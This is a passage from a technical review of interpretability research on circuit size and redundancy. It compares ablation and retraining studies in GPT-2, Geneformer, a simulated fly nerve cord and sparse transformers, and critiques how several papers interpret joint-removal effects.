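In GPT-2 small, Anani and colleagues compared certified circuits with ordinary EAP-IG circuits at the size where each first reached its best accuracy. Both reached 100 percent, but the certified circuits had 58 percent fewer edges on IOI and 75 percent fewer on Greater-Than. Many of the edges in the ordinary circuits were therefore unnecessary for accuracy and probably left over from the search. The certified IOI circuit still has about 4,200 edges, which is 12.9 percent of the model's edges and more than three times the size of A or B. A guarantee of stability therefore does not make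 a circuit the smallest one available.

The guarantee also covers only changes to the prompts. A different search method, ablation or random seed could still produce another circuit. If a search alternates between two interchangeable edges, both may fall below the threshold, so the certified circuit would omit them.

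## Removing parts together: redundancy tests in three systems

Chen, Jin and colleagues did not remove the unshared edges of their two IOI circuits together, so it is unclear whether either circuit can replace the other. Three studies from 2026 looked for substitutes more directly in other systems. One removed groups of features from a model of gene activity, one deleted a circuit from language models and searched for another, and one removed neurons from a simulated fly.

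### Joint removals in a model of gene activity

Geneformer is a transformer trained on the gene activity of about 100 million single cells, with genes as its tokens. *Exhaustive Circuit Mapping of a Single-Cell Foundation Model Reveals Massive Redundancy* (Kendiukhov, 2026) uses sparse autoencoders to describe each of Geneformer's 18 layers by 4,608 learned features, about half of which match a known biological process.

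Kendiukhov first mapped the influence of nearly every feature in layer 5 by setting 4,065 of them to zero, one at a time, and measuring how features in layers 6, 11 and 17 responded in 20 cells. Each response was measured with Cohen's $d$, the change in a feature's average activation divided by its standard deviation. Consistent effects above half a standard deviation counted as edges, which gave 1,393,850 edges, or an average of 343 per zeroed feature. These edges include indirect effects, so they are not single connections like those in the IOI circuit. They show how far a feature's influence spreads, but not whether another feature could replace it.

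The evidence for redundancy comes from a much smaller experiment with eight groups of three features, most of them from the same biological pathway. Kendiukhov removed the features singly, in pairs and all together, and compared the joint effect on each layer-17 feature with the sum of the single effects:

$$R_{ABC} = \frac{|d_{ABC}|}{|d_A| + |d_B| + |d_C|}.$$

The ratio of the joint effect to the sum of the separate effects is 1.0 by definition for a single feature. It averaged 0.74 for pairs and 0.59 for triples from one pathway. If each of three features has an effect of 1.0 when removed alone, these ratios mean that removing two has an effect of 1.48 instead of 2, and removing all three has an effect of 1.77 instead of 3. The second feature adds 0.48 and the third only 0.29. Of 5,000 measured joint effects, seven were larger than the sum of the separate effects.

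Kendiukhov concludes that the features carry overlapping copies of the same information, and that the model has no logic that needs several of them at once. But when features are removed, a low ratio suggests the opposite. In the small logic networks, the ratio would be 0.5 for the AND gate, which needs both parts, and above 1 for the OR gate, whose parts can replace each other. The rarity of ratios above 1 is therefore evidence against substitutes among these features. A low ratio would fit redundancy if Kendiukhov had restored features to a damaged model, because restoring either of two substitutes brings back most of the behaviour.

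Geneticists interpret double mutations in the same way as the gates. *Genetic Evidence for Roles of Yeast Mitotic Cyclins at Single-Stranded Gaps* explains that if a double mutation has a smaller effect than expected, this suggests that the two genes act in the same pathway, while a larger effect suggests that they act in parallel pathways that compensate for each other. In the extreme case, which *Genetic interaction networks* calls synthetic lethality, the organism survives either mutation alone but not both.

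A single pathway is plausible in Geneformer too, because each group contained one feature each from layers 0, 5 and 11, and the earlier features may feed the later ones. *Causal Circuit Tracing Reveals Distinct Computational Architectures in Single-Cell Foundation Models* (Kendiukhov, 2026) describes such a chain, in which a DNA-damage feature in layer 0 affects another in layer 5, which in turn affects a cell-division feature in layer 17. Removing the first feature in a chain already weakens the second, so removing both has little more effect than removing the first alone. The paper even interprets the drop in later features after most removals as a sign that features carry necessary rather than redundant information. Choosing all three features from the same layer would rule out chains.

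### When the measure saturates

A low ratio can also arise without a chain, because a feature's activation cannot fall below zero. Geneformer's autoencoders keep the 32 strongest features at each token and set the rest to zero. Once one removal has pushed a feature out of the top 32, a second removal cannot lower it further.

Even well above that floor, independent effects need not add up. Suppose each of three removals cuts whatever activity remains in the target by 52 percent. One removal leaves 48 percent of the original activity, two leave 23 percent and three leave 11 percent. The losses are 0.52, 0.77 and 0.89, so

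$$\frac{0.77}{2 \times 0.52} = 0.74, \qquad \frac{0.89}{3 \times 0.52} = 0.57.$$

These ratios nearly match the published ones, including the drop from pairs to triples that Kendiukhov takes as a sign of deepening redundancy. The match is only suggestive, since Cohen's $d$ is not a percentage of activity, but it shows that the sum may be the wrong baseline. Geneticists usually multiply instead. *Advancing Risk Gene Discovery Across the Allele Frequency Spectrum* explains that in yeast experiments, the expected fitness of a double mutant is the product of the two single mutants' fitness values.

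Researchers could test for saturation by halving each feature instead of deleting it, which would keep the targets further from the floor. If the ratio then rose towards 1, that would suggest saturation, whereas with a chain it should stay low.

### Searching again after removing the animacy circuit

*Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* tested whether there is another circuit once the first is removed. The task is to continue a passive sentence with the right kind of noun. "The bridge was inspected by the" calls for a person such as "engineer", while "The bridge was flooded by the" calls for a thing such as "storm". The score compares the average logits of several hundred nouns of each kind.

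In each of four models, the researchers deleted the smallest circuit they had found with a faithfulness of at least 0.85, then ran EAP-IG again on the remaining edges. In a second version, they deleted only the 20 highest-ranked edges. In the table, all connections between the same two components count as one edge, and the last three columns give faithfulness.

| Model | Edges in circuit | Whole model without top 20 | Best new circuit without top 20 | Best new circuit without full circuit |
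|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 1,342 | 0.014 | 0.024 | 0.0004 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 16,806 | 0.031 | 0.033 | 0.0002 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 4,992 | 0.056 | 0.056 | 0.00007 |
| Qwen 3 4B | 12,017 | 0.015 | 0.016 | 0.00003 |

The search found no usable second circuit in any model. This rules out the simplest kind of redundancy, in which two separate routes can each do the task alone, at least for these prompts and this way of deleting edges. The top 20 edges are also unusually important, since faithfulness stayed at 0.58 or higher whenever the researchers removed a different set of 20 from the 200 highest-ranked edges.

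However, the new search shows little that the removal didn't already show. Any new circuit can only use the remaining edges, and without the top 20 those edges fail even when all of them are active. A subset of them could do better only by leaving out edges that interfere with the answer, and doing so gained at most about 0.01.

The paper acknowledges that other forms of redundancy may exist. A backup might appear only with a different objective or different data, or it might be spread over a much larger set of edges. The last possibility looks unlikely once the top 20 edges are removed, because all the remaining edges together recover at most 0.056.

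More seriously, two routes may share a bottleneck. The connection from the input to the first MLP block has one of the highest scores in these circuits, and it matters for many unrelated tasks. If it is among the deleted edges, any second route that starts there fails too. The deleted circuits are also large enough to contain both a main route and its backup. Researchers could look for substitutes around the bottleneck by leaving the top 20 edges in place, deleting the rest of the circuit, and searching again.

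### Three neurons in a simulated fly

The third case has a much smaller core. Pugliese and colleagues built a 4,604-neuron simulation of walking from the wiring map of a fly's nerve cord, then reduced it to 148 neurons. Mahdavi, Zamanifar and colleagues (2026) tested this reduced circuit in *ApproxBrain*. The circuit consists of one stimulated neuron, the 144 motor neurons whose rhythm counts as walking, and three interneurons, numbered 277, 617 and 1167. The stimulated neuron and the motor neurons stay in place in every test because they provide the input and the measured output.

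Mahdavi and colleagues ran each version with 32 random settings of the simulation's parameters. The loss is the average drop in a rhythm score that ranges from 0 to 1, and a run passes if it scores at least 0.5.

| Neurons kept besides the fixed 145 | Total | Average loss | Runs that pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three interneurons | 148 | 0.017 | 32 |
| Any two of the three | 147 | 0.912 | 0 |
| Any one of the three | 146 | 0.912 | 0 |
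| None | 145 | 0.912 | 0 |
| The three and 73 random others | 221 | 0.009–0.024 | 32 |
| 76 random others | 221 | 0.912 | 0 |
| 277, 617 and neuron 86 | 148 | 0.078 | 31 |
| The three and neuron 86 | 149 | 0.0004 | 32 |

Losing any one of the three neurons is as bad as losing all three, while the 73 extra neurons make almost no difference. The figure of 221 comes from one of the study's own searches, which stopped there when it reached its limit of 400 tests. A researcher who saw only that result might conclude that walking takes 76 interneurons, although 73 of them remain only because the search ended early.

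The three interneurons also show how misleading the Geneformer ratio can be. The joint loss equals each single loss, so the ratio is about 0.33, lower than in any of the Geneformer groups. Read as Kendiukhov reads it, that would make these neurons extremely redundant, yet none of them can make up for the loss of another. Mahdavi and colleagues avoid this mistake with a signed measure,

$$\gamma_{ij} = D(\varnothing) + D(\{i,j\}) - D(\{i\}) - D(\{j\}),$$

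where $D$ is the loss after removing the neurons in brackets. It is positive for substitutes and negative when one removal already does the damage. For neurons 277 and 617 it is −0.89. They note that this would fit a chain but doesn't prove one.

The last two rows of the table show that neurons 86 and 1167 can substitute for each other. Starting from the 149-neuron circuit, removing neuron 86 alone raises the loss to 0.017, and removing 1167 alone raises it to 0.078. Removing both raises it to 0.912, nearly ten times the sum of the two single effects. Neuron 1167 is therefore indispensable in the 148-neuron circuit only because neuron 86 is already off. Two of seven searches kept 86 instead of 1167. To test whether 1167 is necessary in the full simulation, researchers would have to remove it while all the other neurons are running.

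Neuron 86 is also more than a spare. Adding it to the 148-neuron circuit reduced the worst loss across the 32 runs from 0.332 to 0.004. A pass-or-fail test doesn't show this difference, since all 32 runs pass with or without it. Whether the smallest circuit is unique also depends on the standard. Replacing neuron 1167 with neuron 86 gives an acceptable circuit if the limit on average loss is 0.10, but not if it is 0.05. All of these results describe the simulation, and Mahdavi and colleagues do not claim that a living fly could walk with so few neurons.

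### Copies and different parts with the same function

Each of the three interneurons has a partner of the same cell type on the other side of the body. In this simulation, swapping any of them for its partner stops the walking rhythm, and adding all three partners changes nothing. Neuron 86 can largely replace neuron 1167, even though the two belong to different cell types.

Biologists have separate terms for these two kinds of substitute. *Degeneracy measures in biologically plausible random Boolean networks* defines redundancy as identical parts having the same function, and degeneracy as different parts being able to do the same or similar jobs. Giulio Tononi, Olaf Sporns and Gerald Edelman proposed mathematical measures of both in 1999. Edelman and Joseph Gally argued in 2001 that engineers usually make systems robust with planned duplicates, whereas evolved systems contain many parts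 whose functions partly overlap. Whitacre's *Degeneracy* (2010) adds that degenerate parts are interchangeable under some conditions and do different things under others. For example, cells can break down glucose by two pathways that can replace each other but have different overall effects.

The use of "redundancy" varies even within biology. In *Degeneracy and Redundancy in Active Inference*, Sajid, Parr and colleagues (2020) compare degeneracy to being able to lift a cup with either hand, and redundancy to using both hands when one is enough. Two brain lesions together can do more harm than the sum of their separate effects, which they attribute to degeneracy rather than redundancy. "Redundant" may therefore refer to different patterns of damage in different studies.

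Researchers have to remove parts on more than one task to distinguish copies from degenerate parts, because on a single task, removing either kind does little harm until its substitute is removed too. Removing an exact copy should do little harm on any task as long as the original remains, while removing a degenerate part should hurt performance on at least one. By this standard, the backup name movers in GPT-2 small look degenerate, since they also move names in ordinary text.

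### What the tests cost

Large systems have too many combinations of parts to test them all. Kendiukhov needed 17.7 hours on a single Apple computer to remove 4,065 features one at a time. At the same speed, testing all 8.3 million pairs of those features would take about four years, and testing all 11.2 billion triples about 5,600 years. In the fly simulation there are 14.8 billion ways to choose three interneurons from the 4,459 candidates, so Mahdavi and colleagues cannot rule out that another three would also work. Testing all pairs is practical only for small circuits, such as those in models retrained to have smaller circuits.

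Finding no substitutes in a few dozen random pairs is weak evidence that none exist, because most pairs don't interact. In the fly simulation, all 24 random pairs had an interaction of exactly zero. In yeast, fewer than 5 percent of double mutants differ from the expected result, according to *Advancing Risk Gene Discovery Across the Allele Frequency Spectrum*. Looking for another circuit after removing the first takes only one more search, but a negative result rules out only the circuits that this search could find.

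To make joint removals more efficient, one of the fly searches first removes all the candidates together. If walking fails, it splits them into groups and tests each group. When the simulation can still walk without a group, the search removes the whole group at once. Five of seven attempts got down to 148 neurons in 66 to 97 tests, while the other two stalled at 319 and 4,046.

The same search can also reveal redundancy. A network may be able to lose either of two groups while the other remains, so the search has to check whether it can remove both at once. In small test networks with a known structure, this check failed about 73 percent of the time when the network contained a redundant pair, and never when the parts' effects added up or when the task needed both parts. Researchers could record these failures during an ordinary search and then test only the groups involved, part by part.

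## Retraining a model so that its circuit shrinks

Most of the searches described so far looked for the smallest circuit already in the network, without changing its weights. Researchers can also retrain the network until a smaller circuit is enough. If the same behaviour then runs on a tenth of the edges, the other nine-tenths were not necessarily idle or redundant before retraining, because the retraining may have moved their computation to the edges that remain.

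### Cutting and retraining in turns

The method in Senthil Kumar's *Circuit Condensation* starts with every edge of a model active. It ranks the edges with EAP-IG and cuts the weakest 30 percent by making them carry activations from the corrupted prompt. It then trains a low-rank adapter, a small set of extra weights that adjusts the model's existing ones, for up to 500 steps to match the pruned model's output probabilities to those of the original model. If the result passes two checks on separate data, the method keeps the cut and ranks the remaining edges again. Otherwise it undoes both the cut and the training and tries a cut half as large.

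The aim is to solve

$$\min_{z,\theta} \|z\|_0 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \text{acc}(z,\theta) \ge \text{acc}_{\text{full}} - 0.05 \quad \text{and} \quad \frac{\text{PPL}(\theta)}{\text{PPL}_{\text{original}}} \le 1.05,$$

where $z$ marks the edges that remain, $\|z\|_0$ is their number and $\theta$ is the adapter. PPL is perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, which guards against damage to other abilities. The adapter learns from the original model's probabilities because training on the right answers could teach it to solve the task afresh through whatever edges were left.

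Senthil Kumar tested eight models with up to 4 billion parameters on four tasks: IOI, subject–verb agreement, repeating an earlier sequence (induction) and completing Python documentation. In 30 of 32 settings, the condensed circuit was smaller than the one EAP-IG found in the original model. It was 8.1 times smaller on average and 316 times smaller at most. The same search without an adapter gave larger circuits in 29 of 32 settings, so most of the reduction comes from changing the weights.

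| Task | Reduction against EAP-IG | Reduction against the same search with fixed weights |
|---|---|---|
| IOI | 17.7× | 22.7× |
| Induction | 18.2× | 12.4× |
| Agreement | 5.1× | 4.5× |
| Documentation | 2.7× | 2.4× |

The edge counts are not comparable with those in most other studies, because this graph treats all the heads in a layer as one receiver, which gives GPT-2 small 2,041 edges instead of 32,491. The counts also leave out the adapter, which has only 1 to 2 percent as many parameters as the model but changes weights in every layer.

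The models lost some general ability when their circuits shrank. On WikiText-2, a collection of Wikipedia articles that the search never used, perplexity rose by a median of 9 percent, and more than half of the models would have exceeded the 5 percent limit. The text that the search used to check this limit included prompts much like those in the IOI and documentation tasks.

### What makes the circuit shrink

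Training the adapter without cutting any edges left the importance scores about as spread out as before. Cutting straight to the final size and then retraining also failed for the smallest circuits. For circuits with at most 16 edges, median accuracy was 0.965 after gradual cutting but 0.026 after a single cut, even with four times the training allowed in one round of gradual cutting. With a random set of at most 16 edges, median accuracy was 0.001, so the adapter cannot build the behaviour out of just any edges.

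Ordinary fine-tuning had a weaker effect. When Senthil Kumar trained models on the right answers and then ran EAP-IG, the circuits were about half the size of those in the original models. A twofold difference in circuit size between two versions of a model may therefore reflect only how much each was trained on the task.

Condensing a task usually shrank only that task's circuit. After condensing one task, Senthil Kumar searched for circuits for all four, in both the retrained and the original model. Condensing IOI shrank its circuit by a factor of 16, and the factors for induction, agreement and documentation were 8, 4 and 2. Whichever task was condensed, the median change for the other three was zero, although some individual circuits did change, mostly those for agreement. The procedure therefore does not simplify the model as a whole. The result also doesn't show that the discarded edges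 were dedicated to the condensed task, since they are still in the model and other tasks may still use them.

### Which heads remain on the IOI task

In GPT-2 small, Senthil Kumar compared the condensed IOI circuit with an equally accurate circuit from the original model. The table gives medians over three runs.

| | Condensed circuit | Circuit in the original model |
|---|---|---|
| Edges | 58 | 256 |
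| Heads | 24 | 61 |
| Heads with a role in the published 26-head circuit | 17 | 25 |
| KL divergence from the original model's predictions | 0.056 | 0.50 |

The condensed circuit keeps all three name movers but drops three of the eight backups and both previous-token heads. Losing some backups is unsurprising, because EAP-IG ranks edges while the name movers are working, when the backups contribute little. The retrained model still contains the dropped heads, but nobody has removed its name movers to see whether the backups still respond.

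Another experiment suggests that the original model has more routes to the answer than the condensed circuit does. Senthil Kumar replaced the signal that the S-inhibition heads send to the name movers with the signal from a prompt that has a different answer. According to the published account of the circuit, the model's answer should change to match. It did so in 93 percent of cases in the condensed circuit, 73.5 percent in the larger circuit and 64.5 percent in the full original model. In the remaining cases, other paths presumably preserved the old answer. If so, some of the parts that condensation leaves out were active in the original model.

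### Testing every subset

A circuit of 12 edges has only 4,096 subsets, few enough to test them all. Senthil Kumar did this for the 19 runs that ended with small enough circuits. In 11 of them, no smaller subset of the circuit was faithful. Seven of the other eight circuits had one to three edges too many, and in the eighth the search had kept 12 edges where 3 were enough.

Judging by the reported sizes, 17 of the 19 runs used one of two Gemma models. These models are unusual because retraining improved their perplexity on the text used for the check, so the limit on lost ability rarely stopped the cutting. Some of their circuits have only three edges, but a lot of computation can happen inside the few components those edges connect.

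"Exactly minimal" also applies only to subsets of the circuit that the search returned, with its adapter fixed, so a different procedure may find a smaller circuit. When Senthil Kumar trained the edge masks and the adapter together, without the gradual cutting, he found a valid IOI circuit in GPT-2 small with 5 edges instead of 58. That method was much less reliable and found no valid circuit in 20 of the 32 settings.

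Most edges in the larger condensed circuits can each be removed on their own without much loss of accuracy. The median share of edges whose removal lowered accuracy by at least 5 percentage points was between 2.5 and 15 percent, depending on the task. In circuits with at most eight edges, it was 100 percent.

Senthil Kumar also removed edges in pairs in 48 of the runs, and every circuit contained at least one pair that interacted. In 87 percent of the strong interactions, the joint effect was smaller than the sum of the separate effects. An AND gate produces this pattern, but saturation can also produce it, as it may have done in Geneformer. Substitutes would make the joint effect larger than the sum, so there is little sign of them in the condensed circuits.

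### Were the discarded edges idle?

The search with fixed weights gives the best evidence on this question. It could have cut any idle edges, and all but one of any set of exact copies, yet its circuits were 7.4 times larger on average. The search is imperfect and probably left some useless edges in place, but they are unlikely to explain most of the difference.

A more natural explanation is that many edges each contributed a little, as in an ADDER gate. Suppose ten edges each contribute 0.3 to a total logit difference of 3, and a circuit must keep a logit difference of at least 2.7. The circuit then needs nine edges. If retraining raises one edge's contribution to 2.7, that edge is enough by itself. The circuit shrinks from nine edges to one, although none of the original nine was unused or duplicated another.

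The condensed circuits use edges that mattered in the original model. A typical EAP-IG circuit from the original model contained all of the condensed circuit's edges, compared with 8 percent expected by chance. The method partly explains this overlap, because the first round of cuts uses a ranking of the original model's edges. The overlap also shows only that the edges are the same, and their weights have changed.

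Senthil Kumar also tested whether the condensed circuit can predict the original model's mistakes. The measure was AUROC, which here is the chance that a circuit favours the right answer less on a prompt the original model gets wrong than on one it gets right. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. Across 11 settings on agreement and induction, the median was 0.894 for the condensed circuit and 0.645 for a circuit with the same number of edges taken from the original model.

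The second circuit is a weak baseline, because so few edges may not be enough to perform the task with the original weights. On IOI in GPT-2 small, the original model's circuit performed at chance in two of three runs when cut to the size of the condensed one. At full size, the original model's circuits had a median AUROC of 0.981. In four settings the full-size circuit was the whole graph, which guaranteed a perfect score, but it also scored higher than the condensed circuit in the other seven. The edges left out of the condensed circuit therefore seem to carry information about when the original model fails.

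Good predictions would not show that the condensed circuit uses the same mechanism as the original model, either. The adapter's training made the circuit imitate the original model's output probabilities, and a network that works quite differently inside could learn to make the same mistakes.

Two experiments would test more directly whether the discarded edges were needed. The first is to run the condensed circuit with the adapter switched off. If it still works, the other edges were unnecessary even with the original weights. The second is to remove those other edges, as a group, from the full original model. If this does serious damage, the edges were not idle.

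### Training with most weights at zero

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers on Python code, keeping the connections sparse from the start. After each training step, they set all but the largest weights to zero. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero. They then searched for circuits that perform 20 simple tasks, such as choosing the right closing bracket. A node in these circuits is a single neuron or channel, and an edge is a single nonzero weight.

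At the same level of performance on the tasks, the sparse model's circuits had about 16 times fewer edges than those of an ordinary, dense model that predicted code equally well. Part of this gap may come from how edges are counted. The search removes nodes, and in a dense model nearly every possible connection between the remaining nodes has a nonzero weight, so a dense circuit can have many more edges than a sparse one with the same number of nodes.

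The smallest example is a circuit of 12 nodes and 9 edges that closes a string of text with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. One neuron in the first MLP block detects opening quotation marks, and another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. A later attention head uses the first signal to find the opening mark and copies the second signal to the end of the string, where it selects the matching mark. The main parts of this circuit have 41 edges in total, including those outside the circuit, so even here most of their connections probably serve other purposes.

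Sparse training did not remove all redundancy. In a circuit that counts nested brackets, two attention layers write almost the same signal to one channel. Gao and colleagues found that replacing the second layer's signal with a rescaled copy of the first layer's did about a sixth as much harm as deleting it. They then left the second layer out of their description of the circuit.

Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense models of similar ability. Setting more weights to zero while keeping the total number fixed made circuits smaller but predictions worse. When the total was increased and the number of nonzero weights stayed the same, circuits got smaller and predictions improved.

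This doesn't show what the extra edges in the dense model did, because the sparse model is a different network. Gao and colleagues suspect that dense models pack many concepts into the same neurons, so each concept is spread over many neurons. If so, the extra parts of a dense circuit are shared with other behaviours rather than being spare copies.

*Weight-sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful* (Drori, 2026) repeated the main comparison and again found smaller circuits in sparse models on two of three tasks. On the third, only some of the sparse models had smaller circuits. But the search could also find a circuit for a behaviour that the model did not have. Drori looked for a circuit that continued sentences about men with "is" and sentences about women with "when", and about 30 nodes did this with over 95 percent accuracy. Choosing correctly between "he" and "she" took about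 10 nodes. The two nearly disjoint IOI circuits lacked this kind of control.

In a simplified IOI task, the model had to refer back to the first of two people as "him" or "her". Drori ran the search 100 times on prompts in which the two people had different genders. Many of the resulting circuits failed almost completely when both people had the same gender, although the full model got 81 percent of those prompts right. Drori used zero ablation because it gave smaller circuits than the mean ablation that Gao and colleagues had used, but later thought this might have been a mistake. Choosing a method because it gives smaller circuits can thus make those circuits less faithful to the full model.

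### Making attention sparse after training

Draye, Lei and colleagues (2025), in *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training*, retrained existing models so that each attention head reads from very few tokens. Their method puts a gate on every attention edge, which here means a link between two tokens within one head. Training reduces the expected number of open gates as far as possible while keeping the model's prediction error below a fixed limit:

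$$\min_{\theta} \sum_{l} \mathbb{E}\big[|A_l|\big] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \text{CE} \le \tau .$$

$|A_l|$ is the number of open gates in layer $l$, CE is the prediction error, and $\tau$ is a limit slightly above the original model's error. After retraining, GPT-2 small used 0.22 percent of its attention edges, and OLMo-7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters, used 0.44 percent.

Circuits also shrank, although the training did not target any task. To recover 90 percent of GPT-2's preference for the right answer on a copying prompt, Draye and colleagues needed 61 heads in the original model and 9 in the sparse one. On the other tasks, the circuits in the sparse models had 1.4 to 4.5 times fewer heads and 5.4 to 97 times fewer attention edges. The reduction in heads is more informative, because closing over 99 percent of the gates leaves few attention edges for any circuit to include.

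Draye and colleagues conclude that much of the computation in attention is redundant. This is right in the sense that a model with the same design can predict text almost as well without it. But they also note that a trained model breaks if researchers restrict each token to reading from its few strongest sources without retraining the model. The weaker attention edges must therefore have been contributing something, at least together. As with condensation, the model could do without them only after its weights had adapted.

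### Training that spreads a behaviour out

Some kinds of training seem to have the opposite effect. *Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tuning Enhances Activation Intensity and Diversity in the Internal Circuitry* (Zhang, Hao and colleagues, 2025) used EAP to score every edge in models of about 7 billion parameters, before and after reinforcement learning on mathematics. Reinforcement learning rewards a model for good answers that it generates itself. In three pairs of models, it generally raised the average score and spread importance more evenly over the edges. In one Mistral model, the average score rose by 13 percent on one set of problems. A fourth pair, trained with a method that learns from stored pairs of better and worse answers, did not show the same consistent changes.

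Zhang and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning makes the flow of information more redundant and flexible, but their scores are poor evidence of redundancy. Plain EAP gave both substitutes in the small OR network a score of zero, so new substitutes would tend to lower EAP scores. The higher scores on more edges fit better with many edges each contributing to the answer.

The study does not measure circuit size either, since it scores all the edges without looking for a subset that can do the task alone. Senthil Kumar tried reinforcement learning on the four short-answer tasks, but the models had little to learn from because their answers earned nearly the same reward every time. To find out whether reinforcement learning adds substitutes, researchers would have to compare the effects of removing the same edges individually and together, before and after training.
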